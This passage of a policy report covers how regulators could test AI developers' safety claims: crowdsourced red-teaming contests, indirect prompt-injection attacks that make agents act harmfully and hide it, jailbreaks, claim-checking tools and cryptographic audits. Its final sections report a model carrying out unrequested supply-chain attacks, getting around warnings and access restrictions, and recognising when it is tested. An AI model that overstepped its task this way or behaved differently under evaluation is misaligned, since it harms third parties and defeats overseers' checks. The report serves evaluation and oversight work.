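Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so software usually makes the first decision about each entry. In most scenarios of the late-2025 contest, a program checked whether the model had taken the forbidden action, and a language model scored its final reply out of ten. Dziemian and colleagues based the pass mark on earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data, so another reasonable pass mark might have given a different number of valid failures. IMDA used a simpler method, hiding a different piece of text for each entrant to extract and counting anyone who submitted the right text as successful.

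Entrants also need a way to challenge the software's decisions. In a contest that Gray Swan ran with AISI in spring 2025, AISI's staff reviewed all the appeals (Gray Swan, 2025). Entrants have no reason to appeal when the software wrongly accepts an attempt, so a regulator should also let the developer appeal and have people check a random sample of the attempts it accepted.

Payment affects which failures entrants look for. If organisers pay for every success, an entrant who finds one weakness can profit by exploiting it repeatedly with slightly different wording. If they pay only the first person to find each weakness, slower entrants may give up. Gray Swan divided its 2025 prize money among several categories, including the most successes, the first success against a particular model in a particular scenario, and a newcomer's first success. It also paid people who found harmless requests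 that the models refused, which gave it some evidence about both kinds of error. IMDA reduced the points for each challenge as more people solved it.

Finally, the organisers need to decide who will see the results. After the late-2025 contest, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave AISI and CAISI the full data. It published 95 attacks that had worked on an open-weight model but on none of the closed models. After the spring contest, it withheld the names of seven of the 22 models at the developers' request. A regulator could not agree to withhold names if it wanted to compare the results with a company's public claims. Before the contest begins, it should obtain the right to name the model and publish the number of failures.

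### Four contests that tested safeguards

Public contests have become more ambitious since the 2023 event at DEF CON. Singapore held its first in November and December 2024, and IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* reports the results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes Gray Swan's spring contest with AISI.

| Contest | Entrants | Systems | Attempts | Valid failures | Prize money |
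|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, late 2024 | 54 experts in person and over 300 people online | 4 models | not reported | 1,335, collected in half a day | not reported |
| Gray Swan and AISI, March to April 2025 | almost 2,000 | 22 models | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 | $171,800 |
| Gray Swan with AISI and CAISI, late 2025 | 464 | 13 models | 271,588 | 8,648 | $40,000 |
| Singapore, January 2026 | over 80 invited experts | 7 invented apps, running on 2 models | not reported | not reported | token prizes |

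In the spring 2025 contest, entrants attacked agents that had simulated tools and explicit rules. The 44 scenarios included attempts to make an agent reveal private data or take a forbidden action. Entrants succeeded against every model in every scenario. Their success rate ranged from 1.5 per cent of conversations with the most resistant model, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to 6.5 per cent with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

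The late-2025 contest focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, an entrant usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and conceal it from the user. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants defeated Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and Gemini in all 37.

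Dziemian and colleagues disclose that Anthropic proposed this contest and made suggestions about its design. Anthropic's models did best. Gray Swan had hidden the models' names from entrants, and nothing suggests that it favoured Anthropic. Even so, a regulator should not let a developer help to design a contest that tests the developer's own claim.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the developer Reflection AI, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, and names AISI and its American counterpart as partners. In October, Gray Swan began its largest contest so far. Developers again funded attacks on their own models, with Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI providing $300,000 in prizes.

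The two Singaporean contests are the closest precedents for a contest run by a regulator, although neither tested a developer's claim. In 2024, IMDA looked for cultural stereotypes in the models' replies. It told participants to act like ordinary users, and 86 per cent of the failures took only one prompt. About 69 per cent of the failures were in Asian languages rather than English. IMDA acknowledged that participants' language skills influenced this figure, and described its observations about the models as "indicative signals".

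In January 2026, entrants had three hours to extract hidden information from simulated apps. Half of the challenges were in English and half were in a language of the entrant's own country. All entrants solved at least one challenge in each language, but only six solved every challenge. IMDA sorted the attacks into four categories and concluded that the apps were generally more vulnerable in the regional languages, but its figures are more mixed. Attacks in the regional languages succeeded much more often than those in English in one category, moderately more often in another, about equally often in a third, and less often in the fourth (26 per cent, against 38 per cent in English).

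### Palisade's contest for hidden ability

A developer may believe that its model cannot do something because its own staff never got the model to do it. An open contest lets other people try. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested this approach at two hacking competitions in March 2025, with a prize pool of $7,500 for the AI entrants.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that earlier testers had badly underestimated some models. On one test of hacking skills, researchers had reported success rates of up to 40 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another team raised this to 92 per cent after working for five weeks on the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools.

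Palisade held its first competition with Hack The Box, a company that organises hacking events. Teams had 48 hours to solve 20 security puzzles, and proved they had solved each one by finding a piece of text hidden in it. Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one puzzle. Six of these were AI teams, which ran seven autonomous agents between them.

The organisers had tried to choose puzzles so that AI would solve about half of them, judging by how one of Palisade's own agents had done on older puzzles. But four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 puzzles, another solved 18, and the other two solved 14 each. The best agent came 20th overall, which put it in the top 5 per cent of registered teams, or the top 13 per cent of teams that solved at least one puzzle. The second comparison is fairer, since many who registered may never have made a serious attempt.

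More preparation did not always produce a better score. The winning AI team spent about 500 hours developing its harness, while an individual entrant who spent 17 hours also solved 19 puzzles. Palisade invited nine start-ups that specialise in AI hacking tools, and none accepted. The winning team came from another start-up that contacted Palisade on its own initiative, so a contest limited to Palisade's invitees would have excluded it.

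The second competition, Cyber Apocalypse, was harder and much larger, with 8,129 human teams and 62 puzzles. Two AI teams entered four agents in total. The same start-up's agent solved 20 puzzles and finished in roughly the top 10 per cent of registered teams. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. About two-thirds of the puzzles required contacting other computers, and Palisade hadn't designed its harness for that. If Palisade had been the only AI entrant, it might have concluded that AI could solve only 8 per cent of the puzzles, when another team's agent could solve 32 per cent.

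Suppose a developer had claimed that its model could not solve any puzzle from Cyber Apocalypse unaided. One solution by an agent using that model would have refuted the claim, no matter how many other teams had failed. The regulator would need logs showing which model the agent used and that no person had helped it. Petrov and Volkov rank agents, not the models inside them, so their ranking alone would not refute a claim about a particular model. The developer might also argue that its model had not acted "unaided" because someone had built a good harness for it. The regulator should define "unaided" before the contest starts.

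The competition would be much weaker evidence for a claim about hacking real companies. Every puzzle was designed to have a solution, and no security staff were trying to stop the intruders. The first competition also avoided puzzles that involved other machines.

Human contestants who secretly use AI can also distort comparisons between people and models, because their higher scores make the official AI entrants look worse. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) argues that organisers of online events can rarely detect secret AI use, which makes rules against it almost unenforceable. One event, RitzSec, allowed limited use of AI and banned about a hundred teams after the competition for breaking its rules. A developer could still fairly say that its model solved no puzzles, but a claim that it performs worse than people would be hard to check.

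AI models have become much better at hacking since Palisade's competitions, when Petrov and Volkov estimated that agents could solve half of the puzzles that took a typical human contestant about an hour. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes a December 2025 study with Stanford in which specially built agents did better than most human professionals at finding weaknesses in real computer systems. Gray Swan sells AI security services, so it has an interest in this result. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May, says AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network in 32 steps. The attack would usually take a skilled person 20 hours. A claim that a model lacks a hacking ability would therefore need newer evidence than a contest from early 2025.

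### What contest results can show

One valid failure refutes a claim that a model never does something, even if the entrant searched for weeks or used words that no ordinary customer would type. The regulator must confirm that the entrant attacked a version of the model that the claim covers, with the right safeguards on, and that the reply was harmful.

Organisers should also repeat a successful attack, since a model can respond differently to the same words. When researchers reran successful attacks from the late-2025 contest on the same Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked at least half the time. A failure that doesn't recur still disproves a claim that the model never fails in that way, if the organisers have a reliable record of it, but it is less worrying than one that a criminal could reproduce at will.

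Even thousands of failures do not show how often the model fails in normal use. The success rate in a contest is

*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

where each *p* is the model's chance of failing on one type of request and each *w* is the share of attempts that are of that type. The model and its safeguards determine the *p* values, but the entrants choose the *w* values.

Suppose a model fails on 20 per cent of one unusual type of request and on 0.1 per cent of all others. If one in 1,000 customer requests is of the unusual type, the model fails on about 0.12 per cent of customer requests overall. If contestants discover the weakness and direct half of their attempts at it, the model will fail on about 10 per cent of their attempts. The regulator would need a separate test on randomly chosen customer requests to estimate how often the model fails for customers.

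A contest's success rate can also make a model look safer than it is. Entrants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and failed 99.5 per cent of the time, but many of those attempts were experiments. A criminal who learned of an attack that worked would have no reason to repeat the failures. The contest would therefore not have supported an advertisement by Anthropic that Opus 4.5 "stops 99.5 per cent of attacks". Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their success rates as measures of security in real use.

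The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Entrants in the late-2025 contest could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. Their 8,648 successes were 3.2 per cent of all their attempts but 12.8 per cent of their submissions. The software removed only exact copies of an attack, and researchers later found a group of 63 successful attacks with almost the same wording, so the number of successes is not a count of separate weaknesses in the models.

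Comparisons between models are more reliable, because similar people attacked each one under the same rules. Most models in the late-2025 contest faced between 130 and 160 entrants, who didn't know which model was which. But the ranking can depend on the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest failure rate in the contest. When researchers later tested every model on the same 2,679 successful attacks, Gemini failed on 45 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 51 per cent for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest failure rate both times.

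If nobody finds a failure, the result means little without a record of how hard people tried. The safeguard may be strong, or the prize may have been so small that only a few people tried, and not for long. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports the effort along with the result. In a two-month test of a prototype safeguard, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, although Anthropic offered up to $15,000.

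If people like these found a universal jailbreak once every 1,000 hours on average, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours would be about 5 per cent (*e*⁻³ ≈ 0.05). The result is therefore fairly good evidence that such people would need more than 1,000 hours on average. This calculation treats every hour as equally productive, although attackers learn as they go and share ideas. The result is also not evidence about more skilled attackers, methods that people invent later, or jailbreaks that work on only some of the questions.

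A regulator should record how many people made a serious attempt, how long they worked, what experience and tools they had, how much they could win, and how long each person took to succeed. In IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract information from an app in English, but the same app disclosed information immediately in Khmer. Counting only successes would have hidden this difference.

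The organisers could also include a second model with a weakness they had planted. If entrants failed to find that weakness, their failure to find any in the real product would be weak evidence of its safety.

### Crowds, bounties and expert teams

Open contests look very cheap when measured by prize money per valid failure, which was about $2.80 in the spring 2025 contest and $4.60 in the one in late 2025. These figures exclude the cost of staff, computing and the platform. They also exclude a lot of unpaid work, since Gray Swan gave cash prizes to only 161 of the almost 2,000 participants in the spring contest. The ten highest-ranked entrants received about 31 per cent of the money.

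Companies pay far more for a single failure when it is rare and serious. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it was making its biology bounty a permanent private programme and raising the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. OpenAI still offers much more for some ordinary security flaws, and *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reported a maximum of nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical ones. The biology bounty gives outsiders little evidence about OpenAI's safeguards, because the rules published in April put all findings under a non-disclosure agreement. If no failure becomes public, outsiders cannot tell whether entrants found none or were not allowed to discuss them.

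A small expert team may be the quickest way to refute a claim. According to The Star, AISI's red team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice. The institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. The Star doesn't give the size of the team, but four people on £145,000 a year, the most AISI paid staff below senior leadership, would together have earned roughly £2,000 in six hours. This excludes the much larger cost of hiring such people and building their tools.

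The six hours aren't enough to show that experts are faster than crowds, because nobody seems to have given a crowd and an expert team the same model and the same task. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that clever entrants in the company's first contest, in 2024, could usually defeat even OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within about a day, but those models were older and weaker. Tools also affect speed, since an expert team can reuse software from one model to the next, while many contestants start with none.

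A few people usually find much of what a crowd finds, so a crowd is more like an expert team than it first appears. After the late-2025 contest, researchers identified five groups of similar attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models. Four of the groups each came entirely from one person. A contest can therefore help a regulator find experts it would not have thought to hire. The best entrant on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, and the top ten entrants in the spring 2025 contest won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI.

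A regulator should probably start with a small expert team when testing a claim that a model never does something, since a single counterexample would disprove the claim and the team can keep dangerous details secret. If the experts don't find one, a contest would bring in people with different ideas. A contest is also better for a claim that covers many languages or kinds of user, because a small team can't test them all.

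Finding that crowd may become harder. Fredrikson said that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community had grown to about 15,000 members, but he thought it would have shrunk if Gray Swan had not worked to keep people interested. A regulator that needs speakers of particular languages could recruit them as IMDA did in 2026. IMDA asked a partner institute in each of 14 countries to nominate five people, then trained the nominees before the contest.

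## Checking published claims and reported results

Sprint teams could check what a developer has published about its model by attacking the model, or by building tools that need no new attacks. Such tools could link claims to the evidence cited for them, compare the developer's promises with its later reports, rerun reported tests, or compare the model's behaviour with the developer's own rules. Researchers have already built a tool for the last of these tasks, and others have scored developers' safety policies by hand. The other designs below are untried proposals.

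### Linking claims to evidence

A claim-extraction tool would take in a developer's system cards, policies and advertising, each with its date. It would find every sentence that makes an objective claim about safety and copy it exactly. It would then split the sentence into its separate assertions, because a well-tested claim and an untested one often share a sentence. For each assertion, the tool would note the model version, users and setting, search the documents for the evidence that the developer cites, and copy that evidence beside the claim with a page number. Finally, it would propose one of four marks for an official to confirm or change:

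- supported, if the evidence covers the same version, users and setting, and the result is at least as strong as the claim;
- partly supported, if the evidence backs only a narrower claim;
- contradicted, if the evidence or another of the developer's statements conflicts with the claim;
- not checkable, if the claim is too vague to test or the official cannot see the evidence.

"Supported" means only that the developer has reported suitable evidence, and that report could be wrong. "Not checkable", which is not an accusation, will probably be the most common mark for claims about internal practice, since companies rarely publish minutes or access logs.

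The language models in such a tool might miss a claim in a chart or footnote, treat an aim ("we want our models to be safe") as a claim, match a claim about a new model to a test of its predecessor, or invent a quotation. Ordinary software can catch invented quotations by checking that every quotation appears verbatim in the document, but a person still has to decide whether a genuine passage is relevant. The text-analysis tools from the greenwashing sprint did a similar job for environmental claims.

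Marks also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its surrounding software can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding when those assumptions no longer hold. To do this, a claim-extraction tool could attach a version and date to every mark and reopen the claim whenever the developer updates the product.

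### One sentence traced to its evidence

Suppose the system card for an invented model, Heron 2, contains this sentence: "Before launch, independent experts found that Heron 2 refused 99 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks in every supported language, and our filter catches most of the rest." The tool splits the sentence into four parts and searches the card.

| Part of the sentence | What the card contains | Mark |
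|---|---|---|
| Heron 2 refused 99 per cent of requests | An appendix that lists 1,188 refusals of 1,200 requests, using the version on sale | Supported |
| In every supported language | Results in English and French, for a product that supports 30 languages | Partly supported |
| Independent experts found this | A note that the company's own security team wrote the requests and graded the replies | Contradicted |
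| The filter catches most of the rest | No test of the filter | Not checkable |

The past tense matters for the first mark. "Refused" describes a test that has already happened, and 1,188 out of 1,200 is exactly 99 per cent. If the developer had written "refuses at least 99 per cent", it would have been making a claim about future requests, which twelve failures in 1,200 would support only weakly because the true failure rate could plausibly be between about 0.6 and 1.7 per cent.

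The official now writes to the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, and the developer's answer could change two of the marks. If the developer shows that an outside firm graded half the replies, the claim about independent experts would be marked partly supported. If its records show that the filter caught five of the 12 requests that Heron 2 failed to refuse, the claim about the filter would be marked contradicted, because that is less than half.

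The official should report the four marks separately. One false part makes the whole sentence false, but a headline of "contradicted" would hide the good evidence for the refusal rate in English and French.

### Comparing promises with later reports

A developer's safety framework is its policy for identifying and managing the most serious risks from its models. A promise-tracking tool would take in every dated version of the framework, along with the developer's system cards, announcements and release dates. For each promise, it would record who must do what, what triggers the duty and when it is due. For each new model, it would work out which promises applied on the release date and search for a report showing that the developer kept them. It would also compare successive versions of the framework and highlight changes in wording. It would then produce a timeline that links promises to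 the matching reports and marks those for which it found none.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap that such a tool should find. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (also called a system card), despite a commitment in its framework to share test results.

The same release shows how the tool could go wrong. xAI's draft framework set specific capability limits, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published in August, left out the capability limits. The tool would report a broken promise if it treated the draft as binding, but would find nothing wrong if it used only the final version. A gap in the timeline may also mean that the developer did the work but published it elsewhere or not at all.

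Changes in wording can be just as revealing. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework once defined a danger level for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version removed both the doubling and the dates, leaving officials without a figure they could use to check whether research had accelerated "substantially".

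Software can find a change from "will" to "may", but a person has to judge whether the developer was weakening a promise or correcting a bad one. An explanation from the developer makes this easier to judge. In February 2026, Anthropic published extensive reasons for removing its promise to pause development unilaterally, whereas Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

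California's SB 53 makes this comparison more important, because it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what legally counts as a violation is still unclear. The fines also give developers a reason to write commitments they can't violate.

### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published scores for the frameworks of twelve AI companies. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 on a criterion it did not mention and 50 on one it covered moderately well. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

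The criteria form four groups, which count equally towards the total. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

| Group of criteria | Median score | Score for combining the best provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
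| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the best provision from the twelve frameworks for each criterion. Actual totals ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 per cent. The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately compared a young field with industries that have managed serious risks for decades.

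All twelve frameworks scored zero for a commitment to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

The scores are weak evidence of what companies do. A company that wrote detailed promises and ignored them would score higher than one with excellent internal procedures but a sparse framework. Companies also get credit for having a process even if the process is poor. For example, a company could earn a high mark for defining a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

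Rankings also depend on what the raters count. Here, Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42, which came third, write its framework. They scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

A regulator could use the scores to find promises definite enough to check, but should not use them to rank companies by safety. The researchers published a quotation and an explanation for each of their 780 scores, and sprint teams could practise on these. The organisers would still need hidden cases for the final judging.

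### Rerunning reported tests

A tool for rerunning tests would start from the published details: the model version, the questions, the instructions given to the model, the settings, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. It would list any missing details and try several plausible values for each. It would put the same questions to the model, grade the answers and repeat the test several times to measure the effect of chance. It would then report the range of scores these choices produce and whether the reported score falls inside it.

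An honest rerun can produce a score that differs greatly from the reported one. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) gave 500 prompts from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They were testing a way to secure evaluations, not checking Meta's claims, but their results show how much scores depend on test conditions.

| Conditions | Correct answers |
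|---|---|
| Published score, with five worked examples in each prompt | 66.7% |
| No worked examples | 58.9% |
| No worked examples, and a compressed copy of the model | 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% in three runs |

Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences between the three compressed runs to randomness in how the model generates text. The scoring rule also affected the results. When they left out answers that their software could not interpret, one compressed result rose from 51.4 to 57.4 per cent. A team that knew only the names of the model and the test and the published score could have accused Meta of exaggerating by as much as 18 percentage points.

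A successful rerun can also mislead. If the developer trained the model on the test questions, the model will do well on them again. The tool should therefore include some new questions of the same kind and difficulty and compare the model's results on the new and original questions.

Many of the most important tests can't be rerun from public details, because publishing questions about biological weapons would be dangerous. An official without access to the tests should mark those results as not checkable and ask a testing institute to rerun them.

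### SpecEval and developers' own rules

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude. A tool can turn each rule into test prompts, collect the model's answers and use another AI model, the judge, to assess whether each answer follows the rule. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a tool and applies it to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

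The researchers took 46 rules from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 that Google had published in 2022 for Sparrow, a research chatbot. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated situations in which each rule would matter and wrote prompts for them. It then answered the prompts and graded its answers from 1 to 5. The researchers used these grades to choose 20 prompts for each rule, aiming to draw out both good and bad answers. They checked a small random sample of the resulting 2,360 prompts by hand.

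Their main measure, a low bar, is how often a developer's model follows the developer's own rules, as judged by the developer's own model. Anthropic's model did so 81.6 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 75.9 per cent and Google's 64 per cent.

The researchers chose prompts that would produce some failures, so these figures don't show how often the models fail in ordinary conversations. They chose the prompts using GPT-4.1's answers, which may have made the test harder for GPT-4.1 than for the other models. Google's figure is particularly hard to interpret because the company wrote those rules for Sparrow, not for the Gemini models tested. All 16 models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

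The method is cheap. Ahmed and colleagues report costs of about $60 for generating answers and about $25 for grading them. The grading figure appears to cover only cases where a judge graded its own answers, but even several times that amount would be small for a regulator.

The judges are the weakest part. In one test, a user asked for detailed instructions on giving CPR to an unconscious friend while waiting for an ambulance. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the instructions, and all three judges marked their answers as failures. OpenAI's rule required the model to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. The judges applied the wording strictly and penalised answers that might have saved a life. Since the judges all agreed, using more of them would not have helped, and someone had to read the answers to notice that the rule was badly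 written.

Judge models also differ in strictness. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient and GPT-4.1 the strictest, and their scores for the same model and rules could differ by more than 9 percentage points. Both gave slightly higher marks to their own answers under their own developer's rules. A regulator that used a developer's model as the judge might therefore slightly favor that developer. It should use judges from several developers and publish each one's results.

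Human graders are not an easy solution either. Ahmed and colleagues asked three people to grade 60 answers and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers two graders agree on, and *p*ₑ is the share they would agree on by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The three pairs of people scored 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02.

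Kappa tends to be low when most answers are good. If two people each pass 90 per cent of answers, they will agree on 82 per cent by chance, so agreeing on 84 per cent gives a kappa of only about 0.11. Ahmed and colleagues found that the AI judges agreed with each person at least as well, on average, as the other people did. But this is weak evidence that the judges were accurate, because the people hardly agreed with one another. A sprint would need trained graders and clearer rules to establish whether its AI judge was accurate.

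### Proving which model took the test

Rerunning a test can show that a reported score is plausible, but not that the developer tested the model it sells. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier audits showing that companies may serve compressed versions of a model without saying so. Hardware and cryptography can link a result to a particular model without revealing the model to the tester.

Schnabl and colleagues run the test inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer. Their method has five steps:

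1. The enclave starts up, and its chip signs a record of the software it is running.
2. The developer and the tester check the signature, then send in the model and the test in encrypted form.
3. The enclave calculates a digital fingerprint of each. Changing even one number in the model would change its fingerprint.
4. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that ties the result to both fingerprints.
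5. Customers can later check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint as the one that took the test.

Their prototype ran a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. The prototype handled fewer than two tokens a second. If each test used 500 tokens, 299 tests would cost less than $9 but take nearly 23 hours. The 30,000 tests needed to check for a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take a single machine about three months. Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable graphics processors to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times that of an ordinary run.

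Everyone involved also has to trust the company that made the secure hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack some enclaves. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough to withstand a well-resourced government. That may be less of a concern when a regulator is checking a company.

A cryptographic proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the hardware. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), the tester first states what it will measure and which scores would pass. The developer then sends a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The tester chooses the test texts only after that, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer runs the model and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that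 the committed model got the stated score and reveals nothing else about its weights. The tester can check the proof in less than half a second.

Liang and colleagues estimate that producing a proof for a 512-token text takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Proofs for 299 texts on the largest model would take about 11 hours. These times are sums of separate measurements on artificial data, so a complete run could be slower. The method also measures the probability the model assigns to a given text, such as a refusal. This is easier to prove than whether a long, freely written answer is harmless.

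*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that zero-knowledge proofs still require too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters. The best current models are probably far larger, though developers seldom publish their size. A sprint could reasonably build and test software for these proofs on small open-weight models, but a regulator could not yet expect a cryptographic proof for a leading commercial product.

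If the method is secure, the proof shows that the stated result came from that model and that test, but not that the test was good. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of safety. Scher and Thiergart think many important properties of AI may remain hard to verify even with perfect security, because the science of evaluation is still young. A proof would not have exposed Workado's misleading advertisement, for example, because the company's figure came from a real test of a real model.

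## What testing from outside cannot show

Even a well-designed test of the right model leaves gaps. The testers choose the settings, the tasks and the time limit, and customers will use the product in conditions that nobody tried. A regulator can narrow most of these gaps with more work, but others concern events inside the company that no test of the model can reveal.

### Testing with the filters off

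On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Testers gave the model very hard hacking puzzles in a simulated network. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues describe how it sometimes turned from the puzzle to the simulated internet. There it chose a piece of open-source software the target seemed to use, created a fake identity and tried to get the maintainer to accept malicious code. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target depends on. Other AI models simulated the internet and the people on it, so the attacks harmed nobody.

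Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, as it had in an earlier test to measure a model's underlying capability.

The 29.2 per cent rate of attacks on strangers therefore does not apply to the public product. Souly and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked much of this behaviour, though they did not measure how much. They also designed the scenarios to provoke it, and few customers will ever put Astra in a similar situation. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and the model started with notes about a long series of failed attempts.

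The finding implies that in such a position, the public product depends on its filters and monitoring, because the trained model does not reliably stay within its task. This matters most for any vetted customers who get the model with looser filters. The instructions also affect whether the model stays within its task. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing, the testers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

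AISI's next major result raised the same problem. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a simulated company network with strong defences in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The safeguards were off again. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that no security staff were defending the network and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

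Whether that reply is good depends on the claim. If a developer claimed that its product would not help anyone break into a company, a test without safeguards would not refute that claim. If it claimed that its model could not break into a well-defended network, the safeguards would be irrelevant.

The best remedy is to test twice, once with the filters off and once on the product that customers get. If a second full test is too expensive, the testers could run the saved records of successful attacks through the developer's filters and count how many the filters stop. If they stopped 19 out of 20, AISI's 29.2 per cent would fall to about 1.5 per cent. This would be a rough estimate, because a model that meets a barrier may look for a way round it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did so in 19 per cent of runs in a test built around warnings and access restrictions.

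### Changes after the test

OpenAI published that system card on 3 September 2026 and revised it on three later dates that month. The revisions corrected health scores that a faulty set-up had distorted, updated some of the alignment tests (which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends), and added an appendix on "dots", a new line of always-on agents powered by Astra. Anyone who had tested Astra as a chatbot in early September would have had a recent result for the same underlying model, but no evidence about an always-on agent. GPT-6.2 Astra was also on sale by mid-November.

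A result can also go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a safeguard that had resisted every known attack in January might have failed in March. AISI has suggested retesting after major updates and new features, and when outsiders discover new ways to bring out a model's abilities or defeat its safeguards.

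Repeating a full evaluation after every change would be impractical. A regulator could instead rerun a small automated test whenever the developer announces a change, and run longer tests only when the results are surprising. The developer would have to announce changes to filters and built-in instructions, which customers usually cannot see.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. They usually measure this awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested.

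Recent measurements vary widely with the setting. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, and found signs of awareness in 9.6 per cent of Astra's runs and 2.8 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used more artificial situations and found such signs in 50.6 per cent of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting.

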